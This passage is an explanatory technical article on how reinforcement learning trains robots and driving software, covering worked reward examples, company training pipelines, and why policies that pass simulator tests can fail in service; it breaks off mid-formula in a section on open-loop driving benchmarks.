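# Reinforcement learning in robots and cars: from the laboratory to real-world use, and the safety requirements that follow

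## How does a robot or a car learn by reinforcement?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. The program is never given the right answer, whereas in the more familiar kind of machine learning it studies examples that include the answer. The method first became famous through board games and video games. Engineers now use it to train four-legged robots, robot arms and parts of the software that drives cars. They do most of this training in simulation because a car learning by trial and error on a real street could endanger people.

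### States, actions and rewards

The learner is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes their interaction as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and outputs an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. For a car, the state might include its speed, its place in the lane and the positions of everything nearby, and the action might be a steering angle and a braking force. For a walking robot, the state includes joint angles and body tilt, and the action may be a command to each motor.

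The policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and it often outputs probabilities, with π(a | s) being the probability of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the policy collects more reward. People write the reward function, which is the formula that assigns the reward.

The mathematical model behind reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state and action, earlier history adds no information about what happens next. This assumption fails easily. Bista gives the example of a robot that receives one camera image and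 no velocity reading, so that two identical images can lead to different futures. Similarly, a car's cameras cannot show a child behind a parked van. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, that roboticists therefore typically use a partially observable version of the model, in which the agent's observations give only incomplete information about the state. Designers often give the policy several recent observations to make up for what a single one leaves out.

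A single reward is not what the agent maximises. The quantity that counts is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The objective of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_{t+1}\right]$$

An agent considers only the next reward when the discount factor γ is 0, but when γ is close to 1 it will accept a loss now for a larger gain later, a trade-off that makes up most of careful driving.

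### A worked example: the crossing

Suppose a car is approaching a crossing where a pedestrian stands at the kerb. The policy has two actions, slow down or keep speed. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic short. Keeping speed earns an immediate 2 points for progress, and slowing earns 1. The pedestrian steps out with probability 0.1. If the pedestrian stays at the kerb, the car continues along a clear road worth 10 points of future return. If the pedestrian steps out and the car has slowed, it stops, waits and drives on, which is worth 8. If the pedestrian steps out and the car has kept its speed, it hits the pedestrian, scores −50, and the run ends. The discount factor is 0.9.

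The value of an action, written Q, is its immediate reward plus the discounted average of what follows:

- Q(slow) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8) = 9.82
- Q(keep) = 2 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50) = 5.60

Suppose the policy initially slows 30% of the time. Its expected return is 0.3 × 9.82 + 0.7 × 5.60, or about 6.87. The simplest form of policy improvement would immediately switch to slowing every time, because that action has the higher value. Neural-network training takes smaller steps because the values are rough estimates in practice. Let the probability of slowing be p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is a number that training can adjust. At p = 0.3, θ is about −0.85. The slope of the expected return with respect to θ is p(1 − p) × (Q(slow) − Q(keep)), or 0.3 × 0.7 × 4.22 = 0.886. With a step size of 0.5, θ rises by 0.443 to about −0.40, which raises p to 0.40 and the expected return to about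 7.29. Repeating this policy update pushes p towards 1.

A real policy has millions of adjustable numbers instead of one, and the training program isn't given the probabilities. The simulator runs many approaches to many crossings, and the program uses the outcomes to estimate which actions did better than expected.

Even when the update rule works correctly, as it does in every case here, the result depends heavily on what the designers put in. If the collision penalty is 2 instead of 50, Q(keep) becomes 9.92, and the same update would teach the car to keep its speed. If the penalty stays at 50 but simulated pedestrians step out once in a hundred times, keeping speed again has the higher value, 10.46 against 9.98.

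### Rules, imitation and reinforcement

The older way to make a machine drive is to write the rules by hand, such as "brake if a pedestrian is within so many metres of the lane". Engineers can read and check such rules, but traffic produces more situations than rule-writers foresee. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum (ITF), gives this as the reason for the turn to machine learning.

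Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human driving, or a human operator's control of a robot arm. It needs no reward function and quickly produces passable behaviour. At the crossing, an imitation learner would slow down if the drivers in its recordings had slowed down, but it would have no numerical penalty for a collision. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists three weaknesses: good demonstrations are expensive and sometimes flawed, rare dangerous events hardly appear in them, and small errors can lead the car into situations that no recording covers.

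Xu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has different problems. A policy may need millions of interactions before it converges, free exploration is unacceptable on a road, and safety, comfort, efficiency and legality must all be combined into a single reward. They conclude that reinforcement is suited to refining a policy that can already drive, after imitation has been used to start its training.

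Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, followed that order at the chipmaker Qualcomm. They first trained a model that takes in camera images and text to copy expert trajectories, using about 3.1 million samples. Then they put it into CARLA, a driving simulator, and let reinforcement learning adjust the path and speed that the copied policy proposed. The reward at each step was

$$r_t = RC_t \cdot \prod p_t - P$$

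where RC stands for progress along the route, each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the reward for lesser faults, and P is a large penalty for events such as a collision or a run red light, which also end the run. The second stage took about six days, with 64 copies of the simulator running in parallel and 100 million samples.

On a set of 36 long simulated routes, the imitation-only model completed none without failure and had a driving score of 18.43. Reinforcement more than doubled the score, to 39.89, and raised the success rate to 25%. On a second benchmark, with short routes of about 150 metres, there was almost no gain. A comparable imitation-trained model succeeded on 67.3% of routes, and the version of CLEAR with the same underlying network succeeded on 68.2%. Reinforcement can also raise the total score while making the policy worse at something the designers cared about.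 On this benchmark, the score for handling traffic signs fell from 82.5 to 67.9, although the reward penalised running red lights and stop signs.

*DriveZero* (2026) trained a teacher policy from scratch by reinforcement, without first imitating human drivers, in simulated traffic built from real driving logs. The teacher was given "privileged" information about its surroundings that no real car has. A second policy, the student, was then trained to reproduce the teacher's behaviour using cameras alone. Tang and colleagues describe the same method as common in four-legged robots, where the teacher is given the exact shape of the ground and the student has only the robot's own sensors. Human demonstrations are less useful for these robots, since no person can show a robot how to move four legs.

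A careful maker adds checks to the trained system, whatever the order of training. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, describes training the driving software by reward and penalty in simulation, then running a separate validation layer in the car that examines each planned path. Engineers call such a component a shield if it can also replace an unsafe action with a safe one.

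### What reinforcement usually leaves alone

ITF divides driving into perception, planning and control. Reinforcement learning is mostly used for planning. Perception, which turns camera, radar and laser readings into a picture of the scene, is usually learned by supervised training on labelled data. In CLEAR, Shi and colleagues froze the image-processing network and the language model during the reinforcement stage because they lacked computing power. A fixed controller turned the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

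Maps also come from outside reinforcement learning. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), its cars use a detailed map of the street as another input alongside their sensors. In robots, a learned policy often sits above a conventional controller. Tang and colleagues describe walking robots in which the policy outputs target joint positions or the timing of the gait, and a controller based on a physical model handles the rest of the control. Brakes, anti-lock systems and emergency-stop circuits are ordinary engineering, and ordinary tests still apply to them.

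How much of a machine is trained by reinforcement learning depends on its design. Some developers build end-to-end systems, in which one trainable model turns sensor data into driving actions, so a reward can in principle change perception too. In most machines, though, reinforcement learning trains only one layer, and a failure may come from a part it did not train.

### Frozen policies and continuing learning

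A policy can stop learning when it is released or keep learning in service. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the first arrangement "train-then-fix" and report that it dominates the field. They argue that a machine should keep learning wherever it still receives a usable reward signal after release, because joints wear, goals shift, and situations arise that no training run contained. Their best examples are a code-completion tool that its maker retrains every couple of hours on users' responses and a ride-hailing company's system for matching drivers to passengers. A mistake in these systems leads to a rejected suggestion or a slow pickup, so their success provides little evidence about continued learning in a two-tonne machine.

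This difference is fundamental to approval because an authority can only test a system that does not change. ITF warns that a self-modifying system could rewrite itself after certification, leaving a certificate for software that no longer exists. ITF writes as if automated vehicles normally worked this way. Regulated practice is different, according to a document on AI in vehicle safety systems summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a tracker of vehicle rules. The document states that no learning takes place in the field and that retraining creates a new version. That version must be validated and assessed again before a controlled release under UN Regulation No. 156, which governs software updates. A 2023 UN draft resolution, also described by GlobalAutoRegs, recommended that updates should not significantly change certified functions unless certification resumes.

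A learned driving planner needs to be tested again after each update, because the update can make it worse. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two such planners on new batches of recorded driving, in 24 runs with different methods and batch orders. They then tested the results in closed loop, meaning in a simulation where the planner's choices affect what happens next. No method produced a measurable improvement on the original. One planner had passed 32 of 56 test scenarios. After an update of its whole network, it failed 19 of those 32 and passed 4 that it had failed before. Mixing stored older examples into the training protected the second planner from getting worse in most runs. These updates copied expert driving and involved no reinforcement, and the first planner was the researchers' own, not one in service. The results still give reason to doubt that more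 data from the road necessarily makes a planner better.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

How a policy learned doesn't determine how much of the driving it does. The standard scale for driving automation, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both. These levels are driver assistance. A human must watch the road throughout and remains responsible, even if the car makes every turn by itself. UN rules for such systems, published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, describe them as supporting the driver without replacing the driver.

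At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task on a sustained basis. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system asks. At Level 4, the system needs no human help within set conditions, and at Level 5 it would drive anywhere a person could. Similar learned policies can be used at these levels and at lower ones, but who has to catch the mistakes changes.

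Those set conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other circumstances in which the maker designed the system to operate. A driverless taxi's domain might be mapped city streets below a certain speed, with no snow. Within the domain, the system must handle every reasonably expected situation without a human, so its training must cover at least those situations. If the domain includes crossings at night in the rain, the simulator has to include them too, with pedestrians who step out about as often as real ones do.

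## Which robots and cars in use were trained this way?

By 2024, companies were selling four-legged robots that had learned to walk partly through reinforcement learning, while driving policies trained this way were still used almost entirely in simulation. Since then, Waymo, Tesla and the Chinese supplier Momenta have said that they use reinforcement learning to train driving software. Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from the companies, and the published research, though more detailed, mostly describes other machines.

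### Six levels of real-world success

Tang and colleagues sorted published work on robot learning by where researchers had tried each method:

- Level 0: in simulation only
- Level 1: in limited laboratory conditions
- Level 2: in diverse laboratory conditions
- Level 3: in confined real-world operation
- Level 4: in diverse, representative real-world operation
- Level 5: in commercial products

The levels do not measure how hard the task is or how often the machine fails. They are also based on developers' own reports, often of a single real-world trial, and Tang and colleagues warn that the levels can be subjective.

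Reinforcement learning was most successful in four-legged walking, where three companies, ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics, had reported using it in the control of their robots. Robot arms were further behind. Some warehouse systems that pick up varied objects reportedly used related methods, but reinforcement learning had not spread widely in factory assembly, and no end-to-end policy could reliably pick and place unfamiliar objects in an open setting. Most commercial robots still used conventional planning for navigation, which means finding a way to a goal without collisions. Planners trained with reinforcement learning were harder to interpret, generalised less well and came without safety guarantees.

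The survey found only a few real-world examples of reinforcement learning in driving. One group trained a car to follow a lane by rewarding the distance it covered before the safety driver intervened. Another group put a learned cruise-control policy into 100 vehicles to smooth traffic, with hand-set limits on its commands. For city driving, the survey found only simulations and strictly confined field tests.

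According to the companies, driving has since reached Level 5 on the survey's scale. Part of that change may be a change in what companies disclose, because Waymo was already running driverless taxis in 2024 and the survey could grade only publicly described methods. A product can also reach Level 5 when reinforcement learning has shaped only a small part of its behaviour.

### How Waymo trains its taxis

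In December 2025, Waymo described three programs it adapted from one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model. The Driver chooses the car's path, the Simulator generates traffic and sensor readings, and the Critic evaluates driving.

That network processes a scene in two ways. A fast part combines camera, laser and radar readings into objects and their properties. A slower part, a vision-language model trained with the help of Google's Gemini, interprets rare situations. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. If the lanes beside it are clear, the fast part would find room to pass, but the slower part can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. A decoder uses the output of both parts to predict what other road users will do and generate possible paths.

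The adapted versions are too large for a car's computer, so Waymo trains a smaller "Student" version of each to reproduce what the large "Teacher" does, a process called distillation. The teachers' main advantage over the students is their size, rather than privileged information as in *DriveZero*. The Student Driver runs in the taxi, where a separate layer checks its planned paths.

Reinforcement learning takes place in what Waymo calls the inner loop, where the Simulator serves as the environment and the Critic supplies feedback on the Driver's actions. At the crossing in the worked example, the Simulator would determine whether the pedestrian steps out, and the Critic would help score the result. Waymo's account gives no reward function, so an outsider cannot tell how the training weighs progress against a near miss. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists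 possible sources of reward for such training, including fixed rules, learned critics and comparisons with what would have happened if the car had acted differently.

The outer loop starts with the fleet:

1. The Critic searches records of driverless trips for poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did.
3. The Driver trains on those alternatives.
4. Waymo tests the new Driver in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the fault has gone.
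5. The new version goes out to the cars if it passes the company's safety review.

Only the inner loop is clearly reinforcement learning. Training on corrected versions of past trips is closer to imitation learning, except that the system copies an improved path instead of a human example. The taxis gather the experience, but they receive the resulting improvements only in a later release.

An improvement to the shared network can help all three programs, but an error in it could also affect all three. If the network misreads a type of road user, the Driver may behave badly towards such people, the Simulator may portray them wrongly, and the Critic may find nothing to correct. Waymo's account does not include measurements of how often this happens.

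Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It aimed to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The service was operating in 14 cities in September (L.A. Times, *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*). The cars share ordinary streets with pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, and passengers are not responsible for catching the cars' mistakes.

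### Tesla's two uses of the same software

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called FSD (Supervised) and also runs driverless taxis. The clearest public evidence that it uses reinforcement learning is its release notes from April 2026, reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*. The notes list an upgrade to the reinforcement learning stage of training and give two examples. To improve the car's handling of small animals, Tesla concentrated on harder cases and added rewards for "better proactive safety". For complicated traffic lights, it trained the system on difficult examples collected from the fleet. Adding a reward is the same kind of change as raising the collision penalty at the crossing. The notes don't include the size of the new rewards or a measured result.

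Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's case for European approval, describes the core of FSD (Supervised) differently, as a neural network that learns to imitate safe human driving. The two descriptions are compatible if Tesla first trains the network by imitation and then refines it with reinforcement learning, the order that *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes as normal. The descriptions do not show how much each stage contributes.

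Not every improvement comes from reinforcement learning. Version 15 of Tesla's FSD began to reach customers in November 2026, and Tesla claimed "25x better handling of safety critical cases". According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), Tesla credits a new vision encoder, the part of the network that processes camera images, which it trained on millions of internet videos. Tesla has not defined the critical interventions it counted or said what it compared the new rate with.

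Tesla's driverless taxis and its customers' cars now have closely related software. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, said in October that the two taxi models ran the same software and that customers would receive it as part of version 15, according to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*. A customer must still watch the road and take over when necessary. Nobody can take over in a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi, because it has no steering wheel or pedals. A fault that a supervising driver would correct could therefore go uncorrected in a Cybercab.

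On 25 November 2026, Tesla had 1,556 robotaxis on the Texas register of automated vehicles, 822 of them Cybercabs and the rest Model Ys. Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* had counted 739 on the register on 9 October. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) points out that a registered car may not be carrying riders, and in mid-November the public could take Cybercab rides only in Austin. Waymo had 1,321 vehicles on the same register at that time.

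The difference in experience is much larger when measured in miles. Tesla announced in September that its taxis had driven one million miles without a safety monitor, while Waymo had passed 200 million, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carried a monitor. Customers have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with the supervised system, according to Tesla's submission, but those miles reflect the combined performance of the software and an attentive human.

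### Momenta's models and the research behind such systems

Momenta supplies driver-assistance software to car makers, so a human driver remains responsible for the cars discussed here. In March 2026, Momenta (2026) described its R6 as the first large end-to-end reinforcement-learning model in China to reach mass production. The company said it had selected over 100 million training samples from more than 8 billion kilometres of driving, and that the model then improved through rewards. Toyota's joint venture with the Chinese manufacturer FAW was due to put R6 into cars such as the bZ5 during 2026.

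A month later, Momenta announced in *Momenta R7* (2026) that the successor, R7, had also entered mass production. R7 is built around a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. Momenta first trains this network on recorded driving. It then uses the network as a simulator in which traffic responds to the car, and runs reinforcement learning there through tens of millions of simulated continuations. The announcement includes demonstrations, one of them with a falling apple, but no failure rates.

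More than 800,000 vehicles carried a Momenta system in April 2026, up from nearly 300,000 a year earlier. That total covers all the company's systems, not just R7 or those running a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

*World Engine* (2026) describes a similar approach in enough detail to follow, and its researchers tried it on the development version of a mass-produced driver-assistance system. They began with a policy trained by imitation. For the public version of their method, they ran such a policy against recorded traffic and picked out the scenes in which it hit something or left the road. They used the camera and laser data to rebuild each scene as a three-dimensional model that the computer could draw from any angle. A second network then changed how the other road users behaved, so one recording could yield hundreds of variants, such as a car cutting in earlier or more sharply.

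The policy practised on these variants under a reward for safety, comfort and progress. The researchers also penalised it for moving too far from the original policy, π₀. In its simplest form, such an objective is

$$J(\pi) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where J is the expected return, D_KL measures how differently the two policies distribute their probabilities, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a car that originally slowed at the crossing 30% of the time, D_KL is about 0.02 once training has raised the figure to 40%, and 1.20 if the car always slows. The purpose is to keep the car from losing its ordinary driving skills while it practises emergencies. Mixing real recordings into the training serves the same end.

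For the industrial test, the original policy had learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving. Reinforcement learning cut its collision rate by up to 45.5% on a simulation platform with over 10,000 scenarios. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a policy that is already strong. The researchers then tested the improved policy over 200 kilometres of real roads without a disengagement (the safety driver never had to take over). That distance is much too short to measure a crash rate, since Tesla estimates that the average US driver travels about 1.06 million kilometres between major collisions, over 5,000 times as far.

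*DriveZero* describes a planner trained by reinforcement learning with less help from human examples. The researchers installed it in a small fleet and let it control a car on a crowded urban road. Separate modules in the car detected objects, mapped the lanes and supplied the route. The demonstration fits Level 3 of the 2024 scale but does not provide a crash rate to compare with a human driver's.

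### Robots on legs

Commercial four-legged robots are the best-established use of reinforcement learning outside cars. The makers named in Tang and colleagues' survey reported using it in robots for industrial inspection, last-mile delivery and rescue work. Delivery and rescue robots work close to the public, and inspection robots may share a site with workers. The survey gives no fleet sizes, and the makers' reports do not show how much of a robot's reliability comes from reinforcement learning.

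Four-legged walking suits reinforcement learning. A four-legged robot is fairly stable, so an imperfect step doesn't always cause a fall, and cheap hardware has made it easier for many groups to test the same ideas. The learned skill is also narrow, since a policy that keeps a robot upright on stairs does not decide where the robot should go or whether it should give way to someone coming down.

Two-legged robots fall more easily than four-legged ones because they must actively balance even to stand still. By 2024, researchers had used reinforcement learning to make them walk outdoors, climb stairs, run and jump, but usually in fewer conditions than four-legged robots could handle. Companies had shown more advanced movements without publishing technical reports that would show whether the robots learned them through reinforcement learning.

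That gap in the evidence matters for humanoids, since a video of one at work does not show how it learned to move. Tesla says its humanoid, Optimus, shares the new vision encoder with its cars. The encoder is for processing images, so sharing it does not show how Optimus learned to walk or use its hands.

### Arms that improve with experience

Many newer robot arms run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models usually learn by imitating people who operate the arm remotely. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes how the company Physical Intelligence added reinforcement learning to this method in its model π*0.6.

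The method, called RECAP, uses three kinds of experience: human demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and attempts in which an expert stepped in to correct it. One network learns to estimate the value of a situation, V(s), which is the return the robot can expect from there. The method then rates each action by its advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

In the crossing example, the policy that slowed 30% of the time had an expected return of 6.87. Slowing therefore had an advantage of 9.82 − 6.87 = 2.95, and keeping speed had an advantage of 5.60 − 6.87 = −1.27. RECAP gives the policy this kind of information as an extra input during training, so that it learns what good and bad actions look like. The robot can then learn from failed attempts that plain imitation would teach it to repeat.

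Physical Intelligence applied the method to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, the robot's throughput more than doubled and its failure rate fell by roughly half. These are the developer's own results, and a relative improvement does not show whether the remaining failures are rare enough for unsupervised work in a home or café, where people would often be within reach of the arm.

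RECAP learns by changing the network's parameters. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VLRLA*, tried to make an arm adapt while those parameters stay fixed. An ordinary policy of this type chooses an action from the current observation o and the instruction ℓ. Theirs also receives a history C:

$$\pi(a \mid o, \ell, C)$$

The history contains earlier observations, actions and rewards, and marks where each attempt ended. The researchers taught the network to use this history by training it on sequences in which performance gradually improved. In simulation, they recorded successive stages of an ordinary reinforcement-learning run. For a real arm, an operator produced the improvement by correcting the original policy. The policy made the first attempts alone, then the operator corrected the first third of each attempt, then the first two thirds, and finally the whole attempt.

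Across 12 simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 50.9% for the original model to 63.4%. Conventional reinforcement learning, which changed the model's parameters, reached 60.0%. In small real-world trials, where the arm had to put fruit into a bowl or onto a plate, the original model succeeded in 21 of 45 runs. The adaptive version succeeded in 19 on its first attempt, when it had no history, and 28 on its fourth. The gain of seven over the original model could plausibly be due to chance, although the simulations also showed an improvement.

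A second trial tested more directly whether the arm used its memory. The arm was told to put a power adapter "into the plate", but there were two plates of different colours, and only one earned a reward. The arm could learn which colour was right only from the result of an earlier attempt, and its success rate rose once it had that feedback.

These were tabletop experiments, not a commercial service, but they make it harder to distinguish a frozen policy from one that keeps learning. Two arms with identical parameters can behave differently because they have had different experiences. An inspector who tests such an arm with an empty memory sees how it behaves on its first attempt, which was its worst in the fruit trial.

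## Why can a policy succeed in tests and fail in service?

A test score measures how one policy handled one set of situations, usually in a simulator. In service, the machine responds differently to commands, the mix of situations changes, and the policy's own mistakes affect which situations it faces next. Researchers have measured most of these effects by moving policies between simulations, because measuring them on public roads would mean letting cars crash.

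### The simulated machine and the real one

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a physical machine. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) attributes it to differences in what the policy observes and how the vehicle moves. A simulator can give the policy a complete view of the road from above, while a real car has to construct that view from incomplete sensor data. The same command also moves the simulated and real cars differently, because they differ in wheelbase, steering ratio, tyre grip and the delay before the controls respond.

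Small physical differences between the simulator and the road can make a policy fail. Suppose a car approaches the crossing at 50 km/h, and the policy has learned to start braking 15 metres before a pedestrian. The braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is speed, μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With μ = 0.8, typical of a dry road, the simulated car stops in 12.3 metres. On a wet road with μ = 0.4, it would need 24.6 metres. If the real brakes also respond 0.2 seconds late on the wet road, a delay missing from the simulator, the car reaches the pedestrian at about 35 km/h.

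Engineers of walking robots found a partial remedy in domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's physical properties from run to run. The policy then has to earn a good average return across all of them:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right]$$

Here ξ is one set of properties, such as a particular weight and friction, and P is the range from which the simulator draws them. *Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used this method on Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. The team varied its mass between 80% and 120% of the measured value and the control delay between 0 and 40 milliseconds. They also gave the simulator a more accurate model of the motors. The robot then trotted and galloped without further training on the hardware. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) trained a larger robot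 on simulated rigid ground, and it walked through real mud, snow and running water.

A gait trained with randomisation to work on every floor is usually slower or less efficient than one tuned to a single floor. Randomisation also works only for properties that somebody thought to vary. A designer can list the main physical properties of a leg and choose a range for each, but there is no such list for what a child at a kerb might do. This is one reason learned walking reached customers before learned city driving.

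### A different mix of situations

Even with a perfect physical model, a policy can fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations it was trained on and those it meets in service. Its overall failure rate F is an average over conditions c:

$$F = \sum_c p(c)\, f(c)$$

where p(c) is how often a condition occurs and f(c) is how often the policy fails in it. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error at one in a million crossings in clear weather and one in 10,000 in heavy rain. If 1% of the test crossings are rainy, the overall rate is about 2 per million. In a city where 20% are rainy, the same software makes about 21 dangerous errors per million. Repeating the original test more often would only measure the wrong average more precisely.

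Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *RLinf-VLA*, measured such a drop with a simulated robot arm. After they used reinforcement learning to train a vision-language-action model on 25 pick-and-place tasks, it succeeded in 97.66% of runs under familiar conditions. When they changed the visual scene, the instruction or the movements required, success fell to 77.05%, so the failure rate was about ten times as high. Training helped in both cases, since the original model had succeeded in only 28.13% of runs under familiar conditions and 18.29% under unfamiliar ones. But the gap between the two grew from about 10 percentage points to 21.

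The mix also changes after release. Tyres and joints wear, cities move lanes, and snow arrives in places where a service started in summer. In the rain example, a wet season would raise the failure rate without any change to the software. A frozen policy cannot learn to handle these changes, and retraining can make it worse, as Li and colleagues' updates did.

### How small errors accumulate

A policy can also create its own distribution shift. An imitation learner trains on recordings of human driving. If it drifts 30 centimetres to the left of where the humans drove, its next camera image is slightly unfamiliar, which makes another error more likely. The recordings may never show how to return from where the car ends up.

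The theory of imitation learning gives a worst-case estimate of the damage. Let ε be the probability of a mistake at each step while the car is still in familiar territory, let T be the number of steps, and count each step spent driving badly as a cost of 1. If the first mistake leaves the car lost for the rest of the drive, a mistake at step t spoils the remaining T − t steps. The expected cost is then about

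$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon (T-t) \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

so it grows on the order of εT². Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that pure imitation can do this badly. If the car instead recovers within u steps, the cost is about εTu, which grows only in proportion to the length of the drive.

Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second and one mistake in 10,000 decisions. A drive of 100 seconds has 1,000 steps, and about nine such drives in ten contain no mistake. If the car never recovers from a mistake, the expected number of bad steps per drive is about 50, compared with 0.5 if it recovers within five steps. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the first figure to about 200 but only doubles the second to 1. The first figure is a worst case, since a car may drift back towards its lane without having learned to, but it explains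 why success on short drives is weak evidence of success on long ones.

Training on the policy's own mistakes can bring the total error closer to the lower figure. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), the policy drives, an expert labels each resulting situation with the right action, and the policy trains on those labels. A human expert cannot easily label millions of situations, so *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) used a second policy as the expert, trained by reinforcement learning in a simple simulator with exact maps and positions.

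Correcting a policy can prevent a crash only while recovery is still physically possible. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, separate situations in which a policy will stay safe from those in which it will eventually crash unless something corrects it. In some of the situations that lead to a crash, no correction can return the car to one the policy handles safely. A car can therefore be in no immediate danger but already on course for a collision, for example after another driver runs a red light. Guan and Li trained a correction that acts only where such a return is possible, and it reduced safety incidents by 48% in tests on 1,708 simulated scenarios. Their mathematical guarantee assumes predictable motion and correct boundaries between these groups, but in practice neural networks estimate the boundaries.

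### Rare events

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car once in 10,000 crossings. A test with 1,000 crossings has about a 90% chance of containing no such event, so a policy that brakes for the pedestrian and one that doesn't would usually get the same score.

Failures are also rare in training. *CRAFT* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that most situations a policy visits teach it little about avoiding a crash, and that the few failures make the estimated returns vary so much that training becomes unstable.

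Designers can add dangerous scenes, as *World Engine* does, but this changes the odds of danger in the policy's training, and in the earlier crossing example those odds decided which action was better. A car trained in a simulator full of reckless pedestrians could learn to drive very slowly past every pedestrian, so designers also need ordinary scenes and a test of whether the car makes reasonable progress.

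### Traffic that responds

Many tests replay recorded traffic around the policy's car. If the car moves into a gap, the vehicle behind continues at its recorded speed, although a human driver might have braked. Other tests use traffic that follows simple rules and brakes whenever it should, which can hide a bad decision by the policy.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeSim*, tested the same driving policies in rule-following traffic and in traffic designed to create danger. RAP, a planner with near-human scores on a common open-loop test, scored 60 out of 100 in the rule-following traffic and 52 in the hostile traffic. DiffusionDrive, another planner, fell from 45 to 39. Neither kind of traffic represents a real street, where some drivers yield and others speed up to close the gap. People may also learn how a driverless car behaves and start to exploit its caution, and recordings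 made before the car arrived cannot include that behaviour.

### No resets

When a simulated run ends, the program automatically starts another from a clean state, which Zang and colleagues list among the advantages of simulation. One of their training modes reset a robot's surroundings as soon as it completed the task, and the objective counted a run as successful if the robot had completed the task at any moment. A run could therefore count as successful once the robot put a cup on a plate, even if its next movement would have knocked the cup over.

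In a home, the robot has to leave the cup standing and start the next job from wherever the last one ended. A driverless car that stops across a junction has to get itself out or wait for help. Training can include more of these situations. Da Col and colleagues penalised their expert policy for collisions and for leaving the road but did not end the run when these happened, so the policy also practised recovering from them.

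### Why open-loop scores mislead

An open-loop test removes several of these difficulties. The policy proposes a path, and the program compares it with a recording of a human driver, then moves the car to where the driver went. This resets the car after every step, so errors cannot accumulate. Other road users also never respond to the policy's choices. Even so, these tests are popular because they are quick and give the same result every time.

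The oldest measure is the average distance between the proposed path and the human driver's. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared this error with closed-loop results for seven published methods and found no reliable relationship. The method with the smallest error, 0.73 metres, had the second-worst driving score. A car can stay close to the human's path and still hit a cyclist, or it may take a safe path far from the human's because it passed an obstacle on the other side.

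Similarly, in Shi and colleagues' results on a set of recorded drives, CLEAR had a smaller average distance error than a rival called Senna (0.49 metres against 0.59), but its proposed paths had a higher collision rate (0.30% against 0.18%).

Newer open-loop tests check the proposed path for safety. The widely used NAVSIM benchmark examines a path four seconds long and computes

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

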